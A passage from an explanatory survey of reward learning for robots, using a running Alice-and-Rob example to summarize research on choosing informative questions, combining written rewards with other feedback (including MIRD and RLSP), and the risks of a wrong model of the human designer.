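He and Dragan then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After ten minutes of getting used to the features, the experts designed rewards over four rounds, with each of the three selection rules and from three starting points, for 36 designs in all. The experts had no hidden reward to match, so the researchers couldn't calculate regret and instead counted violations of seven rules: driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering too hard, hitting a vehicle, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road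 and driving in the wrong lane. Rewards designed with information gain led to the fewest violations in the deployment environments. The experts also rated the car's behavior as worse in the scenes chosen using information gain than in the "difficult" ones, which suggests that the information-gain scenes exposed faults in their rewards.

A developer who measures bad driving by rule violations could search for scenes that cause many of them, which He and Dragan say is common in industry. They argue that such a search would miss subtle failures. Several of the proposed scenes that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases showed the car narrowly avoiding a collision. Near misses and tailgating break none of the seven rules. A car can also have a good reason to break a rule, such as when it brakes hard on coming to an accident. Choosing scenes by information gain doesn't require a rule against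 the behavior. A scene is worth asking about if some candidate rewards would have the car squeeze through a gap and others would have it wait.

That argument rests on selected examples, because the researchers never tested violation counts as a way of choosing scenes. They also used the violation count as their main measure of success in the expert study, and that measure would not have captured any improvement in near misses or tailgating.

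### Choosing scenes and trajectories together

In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot chooses an environment and asks the person the simpler question of which of two trajectories is better. It draws varied candidate rewards from its posterior, finds the best trajectory for each, and looks for the pair with the highest information gain. It repeats this search in different environments, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next one.

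In simulations of a lunar lander, a robot arm and a delivery robot, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906. Choosing environments this way usually beat choosing them at random, except in the delivery task, where random movements in random environments did about as well or better.

In a study with 25 participants, who answered six questions per task, the median correlation for the delivery robot was 0.78 with CRED and 0.57 with those random movements. For the robot arm it was 0.97 and 0.75, though that difference was not statistically significant. Participants also found the random movements harder to judge, rating the ease of choosing at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 6 for CRED. This fits the claim by Mindermann and colleagues that trajectories are easier to compare when each is the best one under some reward. But the two methods also chose environments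 differently, which may explain part of the difference.

### When information gain picks poor questions

Choosing questions by information gain doesn't always beat choosing them at random. Park and Collins measured how many comparisons a robot needed before it could predict a simulated user's preferences with 10 percent error. When the reward depended on eight measured outcomes, such as the effort of walking with a device, the robot needed 958 comparisons with random questions and 563 with information gain. At the largest number of outcomes they tried, information gain needed more comparisons than random choice did. They suspect that it favored questions about parts of the outcome space where the robot had hardly any data. Candidate rewards differ there because each one is extrapolated, and resolving those differences does little for ordinary cases.

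Their alternative scores each question by how much it should reduce uncertainty across a set of close comparisons. It needed 413 comparisons in the eight-outcome test and kept its advantage as the number of outcomes grew. They have not yet tested it with people.

Information gain also depends on the posterior being roughly right to begin with. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that learned from demonstrations by someone who paid attention to only some of the features. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a bystander. The robot may wrongly conclude that distance from the bystander doesn't matter, and then use its first questions to correct that mistake.

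The method first checks which features the demonstrations controlled consistently. The robot keeps what it learned about those features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model considers irrelevant have weights near zero. It is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them. In simulation, after five questions, this improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0 percent over ordinary information gain.

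Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, both the corrected starting point and the explanation improved the learned reward, and the explanation made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could find them itself.

In simulation, when only one feature had been neglected, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell. The simulated person was judging that feature alone, so the answers contained no information about how to trade it off against the others. One human participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the neglected feature. The feature queries of Mindermann and colleagues avoid this problem, at least in principle, because Alice sets the free weight while looking at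 complete trajectories in which the other features still count.

### Features that no question reaches

Active inverse reward design uses one training environment, so if Alice's map has no lava, the robot can't learn what she thinks of lava from her answers, whichever reward functions it offers her. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and propose designing environments as a remedy. In assisted reward design, the robot can learn about lava if some environment in its pool contains it. The designer can also add a feature partway through, and the robot then recalculates its posterior from all the earlier proxies with the new feature included.

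The method is limited by its pool of development environments. He and Dragan say that it works best when those environments cover everything the robot will meet, and that a very different deployment could still bring unexpected failures. Their two sets of environments differed only in where the vehicles started, so the experiments don't show what happens when the robot meets something new.

Villin and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a robot that chooses where an expert should demonstrate a task. The reward the robot loses in a new environment is at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Further demonstrations don't reduce the other, which depends on how much the new environment involves parts of the reward that no environment in the pool reveals. The proof assumes that the reward is linear and that the robot knows how random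 the expert's behavior is.

A robot that picked the most informative mazes from a pool of 100 random ones learned as much from 20 demonstrations as it did from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often picked mazes where the simulated expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

The robot can also ask questions without using an environment. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have it ask about imagined trajectories, each just a list of feature totals. Rob could ask whether Alice would prefer ten steps on dirt, or two on dirt and one on lava, without a map that contains either route. The totals are drawn at random from a plausible range for each feature. The robot considers only pairs that differ in at most two features,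 since these should be easier to compare, and asks about the pair it is least sure of. Some imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, but the answers can still help to narrow down the weights.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving, and found that it matched or outperformed learning from comparisons of real trajectories. The answers came from a known reward function or a language model, so we don't yet know how well people can judge bare totals. The features come from a conversation between two language models, which are given descriptions of the task and of what the robot can observe, so Rob will never ask about lava if neither model mentions it.

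## How can a written reward be combined with other evidence?

Alice also reveals what she wants when she isn't writing rewards or answering questions. She might steer Rob along a route by hand, or switch him off when he heads somewhere he shouldn't. Even the condition of her lawn is evidence of how she treats it. Rob could combine all of this with her written reward if he had a single way to interpret it all.

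Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of evidence as a choice that a person made from a set of options. They assume that people tend to choose options that lead to behavior with high true reward. To interpret a new kind of evidence, a robot needs the set of options, C, and a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to robot behavior. It needs the grounding function because a reward can score a route but not the press of a button. The probability that a person with true reward r chooses option c is

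P(c | r) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))])

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and E averages over trajectories if an option can lead to more than one.

| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | Robot behavior that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Any proxy the designer could have written | What the robot does in the training environment under that proxy |
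| Demonstration | Any trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | The chosen trajectory |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off or leaving it alone | Stopping and staying put, or finishing the planned trajectory |

For proxy rewards, the formula is the designer model from the 2017 paper. Alice sees both options in a comparison, but in a demonstration the options are implicit, so Rob has to guess what else she could have shown him. A wrong guess can distort his conclusions.

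Suppose one step of lava separates Rob from a target worth 5 points, and Alice switches him off. If lava is harmless, switching him off loses her 5 points, and with β = 1 she would do it 0.7 percent of the time. If stepping on lava subtracts 10 points, letting him continue would leave her 5 points worse off, and she would switch him off 99.3 percent of the time.

If Alice's first proxy and her switching Rob off are independent evidence given the true reward, Rob can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, as he did with her proxies for two maps. The proxy alone gives w₁ and w₂, which differ only on lava, a probability of 0.468 each. After she switches him off, the probability of w₂ rises to 0.992.

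Jeon and colleagues combined a written reward with other feedback for a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. The written reward, a proxy that worked in two training environments, ruled out many of them, but some of the rest still led to bad trajectories in two test environments. They then added an improved version of one trajectory and a comparison between two others, and every remaining candidate produced the right trajectory in all four environments. They treated each choice as a strict constraint, which is safe only if the person giving feedback makes no mistakes.

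When people make mistakes, the robot needs a separate β for each kind of evidence, because steering a robot arm is harder than choosing between two videos. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were skilled, but less informative when people were error-prone. They suggest estimating β by asking people for feedback on a reward that the robot already knows.

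The environment also affects which evidence is most useful. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to a teacher who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. In a grid world with lava, randomly chosen emergency stops led to lower regret than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, while the two trajectories in a random comparison rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

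### What the kind of feedback reveals

When a robot can learn from several kinds of feedback, people also choose which kind to give. If Alice could have redirected Rob but switched him off instead, she probably thought stopping was better than any redirection. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and model it with the same formula. The options are the kinds of feedback, and a separate parameter, β₀, describes how well the person chooses among them.

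One experiment tested the idea on a grid with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot's route or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction went through lava, so switching the robot off was the best choice. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became surer that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch. In another layout, the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. The robot that considered the meta-choice (the person's choice between correcting it and switching it off) had lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀.

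Assuming that a person chose the kind of feedback deliberately can also backfire. When the simulated person picked it at random, a robot that made this assumption had high expected regret. A real person might use the off switch because it is the easiest to reach. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should drop the assumption if the person seems bad at choosing among kinds of feedback.

### Learning from the state of the world

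People have usually been acting in an environment long before a robot arrives. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use the state of that environment as evidence of what people want, without asking them to do anything extra. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it.

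The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), treats the state the robot finds, s₀, as the end of a history that it didn't see. The probability of that state under a candidate reward θ is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum covers every history τ of a given length that ends in s₀. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 50 percent chance of breaking it on each crossing, and if she did care, a 1 percent chance. The vase would then survive 3 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second. A robot that began with even odds would be 97 percent sure that she cares.

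Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with penalties for changing the environment. In one room, a toy train ran around a track. A robot penalized for any deviation from the initial state immediately broke the train to keep it in place. RLSP left the train alone because the train's position at any moment revealed nothing about what Alice wanted. In another test, the robot had to put a battery into the train to keep it running. The penalties discouraged the robot from using the battery, but RLSP learned to use it because one battery was already missing and the train still worked. With no task reward, RLSP learned to pick apples after finding two in a basket.

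The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. The robot did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting point. Some possible starting points would have taken her past the vase, so the intact vase was again evidence that she cared about it.

These tests used small grids, with hand-coded features and full knowledge of how actions change the world. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-coded features and the known dynamics with learned models, and reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single observed state.

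The robot has to combine the reward that RLSP infers with the one Alice wrote. Shah and colleagues added them, weighting the written reward by a tuned constant λ. The two rewards can conflict, because the inferred reward usually favors leaving the room as it is, while Alice wrote hers because she wanted something to change. Shah and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version, with a prior centered on the written reward. This assumes that what Alice has been pursuing in the room is close to what she wrote for the robot, but these goals differ in a predictable way. Both methods performed about equally well.

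### When two sources conflict

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider a sharper conflict in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. Alice says that she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language may infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from behavior may infer with equal confidence that she prefers cake. She may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. In either case, at least one method has the wrong model of Alice.

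Multiplying the probabilities doesn't help when Alice says she prefers one food but eats the other, because a strong preference for either food makes one of those observations very unlikely. Suppose the robot initially gives a 49.5 percent probability to Alice's preferring toast by 10 points, the same to her preferring cake by 10 points, and 1 percent to her not caring. With β = 1, this pair of observations has about a 1 in 22,000 chance if she has either strong preference, and a 1 in 4 chance if she doesn't care. The robot therefore becomes 98 percent sure that Alice doesn't care, which neither observation suggested on its own.

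Leaving out that candidate makes the result unstable. After one statement and one meal, the odds between toast and cake are even. If Alice eats one more slice of cake, the odds become about 22,000 to 1 in favor of cake. Independent reward design multiplies probabilities in the same way, so it has the same weakness if two proxies conflict because the designer model is wrong.

A better model of Alice would remove the conflict, but nobody expects a perfect one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict, and to act cautiously while it learns more. They start with two estimated rewards, each linear in features, and look for a probability distribution over the true reward.

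### Four requirements

"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" proposes four properties that a distribution over possible rewards should have when two input rewards conflict. One applies when each weight may be wrong independently of the others. Either input could then have the correct weight for any given feature, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other. For example, if one input gives cake 3 points and toast 0, and the other does the reverse, the distribution should also include a reward that gives both 3 points and one that gives both 0.

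The distribution should also include intermediate trade-offs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that can book a flight for $1 (9 hours), $2 (5 hours), $6 (2 hours) or $9 (1 hour). Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually picked cheap ones. The assistant infers weights of (−1, −9) on price and time from what she said, which lead to the $9 flight, and (−9, −1) from what she did, which lead to the $1 flight. She may really want a compromise, so the assistant should also consider rewards that lead to the $2 or $6 flight and ask her before it books.

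Where the two inputs agree, the distribution should be informative about what to do. If both lead a household robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask whether to use it. This requirement has three versions. The strong version says that if both inputs lead to the same average total for a feature, every reward in the distribution must lead to that total too. The medium version requires this only when the inputs lead to the same totals for all features. The weak version requires it only when every feature-by-feature mix of the inputs also leads to those totals.

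Finally, the distribution should be balanced, so that the behavior favored by each input occurs about equally often. Otherwise one input could dominate the other just because its units produce larger numbers.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduce, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behavior that the two rewards produce instead of their weights. As in inverse reward design, it trusts each reward to produce sensible behavior in the training environment, though possibly for a different task. To draw one sample from the distribution, the method

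1. draws a mixing rate b between 0 and 1,
2. simulates a set of trajectories, choosing the first reward with probability b for each one and the second reward otherwise, and
3. fits a single reward to the whole set, using a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose Alice's written reward sends Rob along route A, with four steps on dirt, but a worn track suggests that she usually takes route B, with two steps on grass. If three quarters of the simulated trajectories follow A, they average three steps on dirt and half a step on grass. With the weight on dirt fixed at −1, the fitted weight on grass is about −2.55. Route A then has a reward of −4 and route B a reward of −5.10, so a maximum-entropy robot takes A 75 percent of the time. If only a quarter of the simulated trajectories followed A, the fitted weight on grass would be about −1.45. Repeating the procedure with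 different shares gives a range of weights on grass.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that every reward θ in the distribution leads to behavior between the two inputs:

F(θ) = α F₁ + (1 − α) F₂

where F₁ and F₂ are the feature expectations under the input rewards and α lies between 0 and 1. This follows from the fitting step, which finds a reward whose feature expectations match those of the simulated trajectories. If both inputs lead to the same total for some feature, any mixture does too, so MIRD meets the strong version of informativeness. If b is as likely to favor one input as the other, the distribution is also balanced. The theorem assumes a robot that acts with the same amount of randomness as in the simulation, but that amount can be as small as the designer likes.

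Theorem 2 states that following any reward in the distribution earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two inputs. If the true weights on dirt and grass are −1 and −3, route A is worth −4, route B is worth −6, and the three-to-one mixture averages −4.5. True reward is linear in feature expectations, so no mixture can be worse than both routes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound for combining two rewards, but it offers no protection if both inputs lead to disaster.

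Both theorems concern the environment in which the method simulates the trajectories. The flight example shows that the fitted reward can lead to very bad choices in other environments. An equal mixture of the two inputs almost always takes the $1 flight or the $9 flight, but a linear reward can rank both of these above the $2 flight only if it increases with price and flight length. MIRD would fit such a reward, which reproduces the mixture on this list of flights. On another list, that reward would favor a flight that was both expensive and slow.

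A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features," simulates trajectories from every feature-by-feature mix of the inputs, not just from the inputs, so it includes behavior that neither input would produce. The number of mixes doubles with each feature on which the inputs disagree, so 20 such features would give more than a million mixes.

### Keeping options open

A robot with a broad distribution still has to do something in the meantime. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want it to preserve option value, which means keeping its ability to serve any reward that may turn out to be right. They adapt a method by Alex Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action reduces what the robot could later achieve under various rewards:

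Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)]

Here ∅ means doing nothing, Q_r is the long-run value of an action under reward r, and the average is over the distribution. The robot chooses the action that maximizes Q(s, a) − λ Impact(s, a), where Q is its ordinary estimate of long-run value.

Turner's version subtracts the penalty from the reward, which discourages whole plans that would have a large effect. The adapted version applies the penalty only when the robot chooses its next action, so the robot can begin a plan and pause just before a step that would rule out a plausible reward.

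Suppose a kitchen robot can turn its dough into either cake or toast. It thinks Alice is equally likely to want either one. The one she wants is worth 1 point to her, and each step of delay reduces that value by 2 percent. Making cake now is worth 0.50 on average, but it would destroy 0.98 points of value if she wanted toast. With λ = 1, the expected penalty is 0.49, so making cake scores 0.01. Waiting one step scores 0.49, so the robot waits until it learns more.

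If the robot still has only flour, it will make the dough, because both foods need dough. But suppose Alice might want only pasta, which requires flour. In this example, the robot would leave the flour alone if the probability of this exceeded about 1 percent, because waiting has so little downside. The robot's behavior therefore depends heavily on which rewards the distribution includes.

### The Cooking tests

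Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their two methods and five simpler ones in a small grid world called Cooking, which works much like this example. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. The five simpler methods all work directly with the weights:

- **Sum.** The two rewards are added, which leaves a single reward and no uncertainty.
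- **Gaussian.** Both inputs count as noisy measurements of the true weights, which gives a bell-shaped distribution around their average.
- **Blends of inputs.** The method draws random weighted averages of the two rewards.
- **Blends of mixes.** It draws random weighted averages of all the feature-by-feature mixes.
- **Uniform mixes.** Each feature-by-feature mix has the same probability.

In the most revealing test, one input gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 points for toast, and both gave 1 point for pasta. Neither input would lead the robot to make pasta, so by the strong version of informativeness it should make dough and then stop. But by the requirement to allow for independent errors in the weights, the robot should keep the flour, because both 3s might be mistakes and Alice might want only pasta.

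The table shows which requirements each method meets and what the robot did in this test.

| Method | Includes every mix | Intermediate trade-offs | Strongest version of informativeness | Balanced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | No | Medium | No | Made dough, then cake or toast |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | None | No | Kept the flour |
| Blends of inputs | No | No | Medium | Roughly | Made dough |
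| Blends of mixes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly | Kept the flour |
| Uniform mixes | Yes | No | Weak | Yes | Kept the flour |
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes | Made dough |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Kept the flour |

No method can meet all four requirements in their strong form, because a distribution that includes every mix must include the reward that favors only pasta, which strong informativeness forbids. MIRD-IF meets all four if the weak version of informativeness is enough. Choosing between flour and dough requires a view about how the inputs went wrong, which the rewards themselves don't provide.

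Mixing each feature's weight separately can change Rob's behavior even when both rewards lead to the same behavior. The weights (−1, −3) and (−5, −11) on dirt and grass both send Rob along route A. Taking the dirt weight from the second and the grass weight from the first gives (−5, −3), which sends him across the grass. This is why MIRD-IF fails the medium version of informativeness.

In another test, a hand-written reward favored cake, and RLSP also inferred a small positive reward for cake because the kitchen already contained one. The robot made another cake under every method except the Gaussian one. That method's distribution for the weight on cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left about a 22 percent chance that Alice disliked cake, so the robot didn't make another.

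To test balance, the researchers gave toast 1 point in one input and varied the points for cake in the other from 0.01 to 0.7. They wanted the robot to make dough and stop. Adding the two inputs always led to toast. The two MIRD methods were the most robust, and MIRD did better than MIRD-IF because two of the four mixes favored toast and only one favored cake. With both methods, the robot sometimes did nothing. When the robot happened to make toast in every simulated trajectory, the fitting step could give dough and cake negative weights, and the robot then avoided making dough.

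These experiments all used one toy environment, with five random seeds per setting. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test the requirement about intermediate trade-offs, since it is mainly useful for choosing which questions to ask. They recommend MIRD when the robot has to act on the distribution and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution includes the true reward.

### Later methods for merging feedback

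MIRD reruns inverse reinforcement learning for every sample. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) object that MIRD takes a lot of computation and works only with linear rewards in environments small enough that every state can be listed. They also find reward-rational choice hard to apply to demonstrations, because the options include every possible trajectory. Their method, LEOPARD, compares only trajectories that the robot has observed. It ranks good demonstrations above the robot's own behavior and bad ones below it, then trains a neural network to match these rankings and people's comparisons. With limited feedback, LEOPARD outperformed the usual method of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterward.

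In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections. They averaged the models' predictions, either equally or with more weight on the models with lower uncertainty. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Weighting by certainty wouldn't resolve the disagreement over toast and cake either, because a method with the wrong model of Alice can still produce predictions with very low uncertainty.

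In both sets of experiments, the simulated feedback came from one underlying reward, so the sources could be noisy but didn't conflict about what the person wanted. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested a case where the robot's model was wrong. Each of 500 simulated people gave a robot arm one demonstration and then answered 10 comparisons. When the robot lacked a feature that the person cared about, an existing Bayesian method got worse as it received more answers, because it treated them as evidence about the two features it did know. When no feature was missing, Bayesian methods did at least as well as Mehta and Losey's approach.

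Shah and colleagues suggest that merging may be the wrong response to a conflict, and that the robot could instead tell Alice about it and ask what she wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues intended their distributions as a starting point for such questions but did not test that use. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks in plain language about features that a person's demonstrations left unclear. In a user study with a physical robot, this led to better-aligned rewards than the alternatives, though the questions addressed gaps in the evidence rather than contradictions.

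## What if the model of the designer is wrong?

All of these methods depend on a model of the person who supplies the evidence. When Rob interprets Alice's reward, he assumes that she

- wants him to earn a high true reward,
- usually picks a good proxy, with a reliability β that he knows,
- makes mistakes independently from one reward to the next,
- can predict how a robot would behave under each proxy,
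- chose from a set of proxies that he knows, and
- wrote for a training environment that he knows.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is relatively simple and treats errors as independent. They left modeling designers with systematic biases, and studying real people, for later work.

### Overestimating the designer

On Alice's two-route map, her proxy sent Rob along the dirt, and with β = 1 he gave a probability of 0.063 to w₃, the candidate under which she would have preferred the grass. For any β, that probability is

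P(w₃ | proxy) = e^(−2β) / (2 + e^(−2β))

because the two routes differ by 2 points under every candidate. Raising β from 1 to 3 lowers the probability to about 0.001.

Suppose Alice prefers the grass but wrote the wrong reward by mistake. If her true β is 1, she makes this mistake 12 percent of the time. A robot that assumes a β of 3 will still be 99.9 percent sure that she wants it to stay off the grass. Assuming too low a β is less dangerous, but the robot then learns little from what she wrote. At β = 0.1, the probability of w₃ is 0.29, not much lower than the one third Rob started with.

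Rob can protect himself by treating β as uncertain. If he thinks 1 and 3 are equally likely, he gives w₃ a probability of 0.031, about 25 times as much as when he is sure that β is 3. A robot can also be useful with a wrong β. The robot in a study by He and Dragan greatly overestimated its simulated designers, but its questions still helped.

Mistakes that repeat are harder to handle. If Alice writes separate rewards for three maps like this one and misjudges the grass in the same way each time, Rob multiplies three probabilities that come from one misunderstanding. This has the same effect on w₃ as tripling β, so the probability of w₃ again falls to 0.001. To avoid this, he would have to allow for a mistake that affects all three rewards.

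### How people write rewards

People do make such shared mistakes. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 22 of them had used trial and error on their most recent reward. In the food-and-water study described earlier, 30 experts each set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of these experts, 83 percent reasoned about how good it was to be in each state, but only 30 percent mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time.

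One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on almost every step, even though scoring the states one at a time looks reasonable.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others, as one would expect if designers write with particular cases in mind. They also want researchers to model designers' systematic errors. Rob's current model can't account for this participant's error because it considers only the behavior that a proxy produces, so he would conclude that the participant wanted an agent that drinks. If he knew that designers tend to score states one by one, he could look at the scores themselves and see that the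 participant rated being neither hungry nor thirsty well above everything else.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examines nine published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing how each scores three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine score the crash higher than staying parked.

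The same study works out how many crashes each reward would tolerate before it favored not driving at all. If a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −90, driving is worthwhile as long as 90 percent of trips succeed. On 10-kilometer trips, that amounts to one crash every 95 kilometers. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine was for a racing video game.)

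Inverse reward design would help in some cases where a car's written reward ranks a crash above staying parked. If the car could reach its destination without crashing in every training scene, and did, the designer had no reason to care about that ranking, so it isn't evidence that she prefers crashes. But a learning algorithm that still drives badly may respond to a large crash penalty by never moving, which gives the designer a reason to keep the penalty small even if she strongly wants to avoid crashes. A robot that assumes she wrote the reward for a competent driver could mistake the small penalty for a willingness to risk crashes.

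Thirteen of the 19 publications in the wider survey rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the center of the lane, as well as results. A robot can't easily tell whether a designer values lane-keeping or only thought it would help the car learn.

### Predicting what the robot will do

To interpret a proxy, Rob has to know what behavior Alice expected from it. Suppose she tested (−1, −1, 0) on a learning robot that never discovered the short cut across the grass. It kept to the dirt, as she wanted, and she was satisfied. Rob plans better than that robot, so he works out that this proxy favors crossing the grass. He gives w₃ a probability of 0.79, although the behavior Alice approved was keeping to the dirt.

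In experiments by Booth and colleagues, how well a reward function worked depended heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with three discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. The rankings of the reward functions under different discount factors were nearly unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function kept agents fed for roughly 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

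The experts also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Among those who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 68 percent had abandoned another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Rob would therefore need a record of the algorithm Alice used as well as her maps.

Alice's expectations may change again if she learns that Rob interprets rewards. She might leave out the grass penalty because she trusts him to guess it, or exaggerate it to make sure he notices. Hadfield-Menell describes a game where a person's choices affect the outcome only through the robot. The person can signal a good result by repeating a choice and a bad one by switching, or the other way around. Either code works perfectly if both players use it, but if the robot assumes the wrong one, it can do as badly as possible. The 2017 method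 avoids this ambiguity by fixing each proxy's meaning as the behavior it would produce in a literal robot on the training map, but this works only while Alice keeps writing for a literal robot.

### The proxies she could have written

Rob also has to know what else Alice could have written. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy wrapping and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

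Alice may have been in the same position. If her software allowed no grass penalty below 3, every proxy she could write would have sent Rob along the dirt, and Rob could learn nothing from her choice. He should then leave the probability of each of the three candidates at one third. If he wrongly believes that she could have written (−1, −1, 0), he lowers the probability of w₃ to 0.063.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids with lava to a robot that was wrong about which routes they could choose from. They measured regret by comparing this robot's results with those of a robot that knew the person's real options. When the best route was available to the person, mistakes about the other options did little harm on average, with mean regret between −0.04 and 0.04. Regret could be negative because a wrong belief about the options sometimes made the robot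 more confident in the right reward.

The results were worse when the robot believed the person had turned down a better route that was never available. Mean regret was 0.23 when the robot's list included all the person's real options, and 2.06 when it also left some out. The median was zero in both cases, so a few very bad results, with regret as high as 24.7, account for most of the total.

In the worst results, the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot thought were available. Suppose the only proxies available to Alice send Rob across four or five steps of lava, and she picks four. Rob doesn't know about the five-step option and thinks she could have picked zero or two. To him, she seems to have chosen as much lava as possible, so he concludes that she likes it.

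Realistic blind spots can cause smaller errors of the same kind. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end. The best route for that person avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected this route, and its regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume the person chose from a large set of options, since this makes it less likely to leave out one the person considered. For inverse reward design, this requires more computation, because every additional proxy is another planning problem to solve. They also point out that if the person chooses something outside the robot's list, the list is clearly wrong, and the robot should fall back on safe behavior. All their experiments used demonstrations, so the numbers may differ for written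 rewards.

### Errors in the environment record

The robot avoids lava because it knows that Alice never considered it, so mistakes in the record of her training environment matter more than most other mistakes. The candidate w₂ penalizes lava by 10 points, and its probability fell to about 0.001 when Alice wrote (−1, −3, 0) for the version of her map with a third route across lava.

If Alice did test on that map and knew the lava was harmless, but the record includes only the two lava-free routes, Rob still gives w₂ a probability of 0.45. On the later map, where he can cross one step of lava or take the long way around, risk-averse planning will then usually make him take the long way and lose 6 points unnecessarily.

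The reverse error is more dangerous. The recorded map may include the lava route because someone exported the whole map, even though Alice only ever looked at the other two routes. Rob then treats her zero weight as deliberate and nearly rules out w₂. If w₂ is right, he scores 4 points fewer by crossing the lava than by taking the detour, and if the true weight on lava is −100, he scores 94 fewer. Risk-averse planning is unlikely to protect him, because it covers only the candidates he still thinks are plausible.

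Rob does better if he can doubt the record. If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Alice examined the lava route, he gives w₂ a probability of 0.23. Even if he is 90 percent sure that she did, he gives it about 0.05, some 50 times what he would give it if he trusted the record completely.

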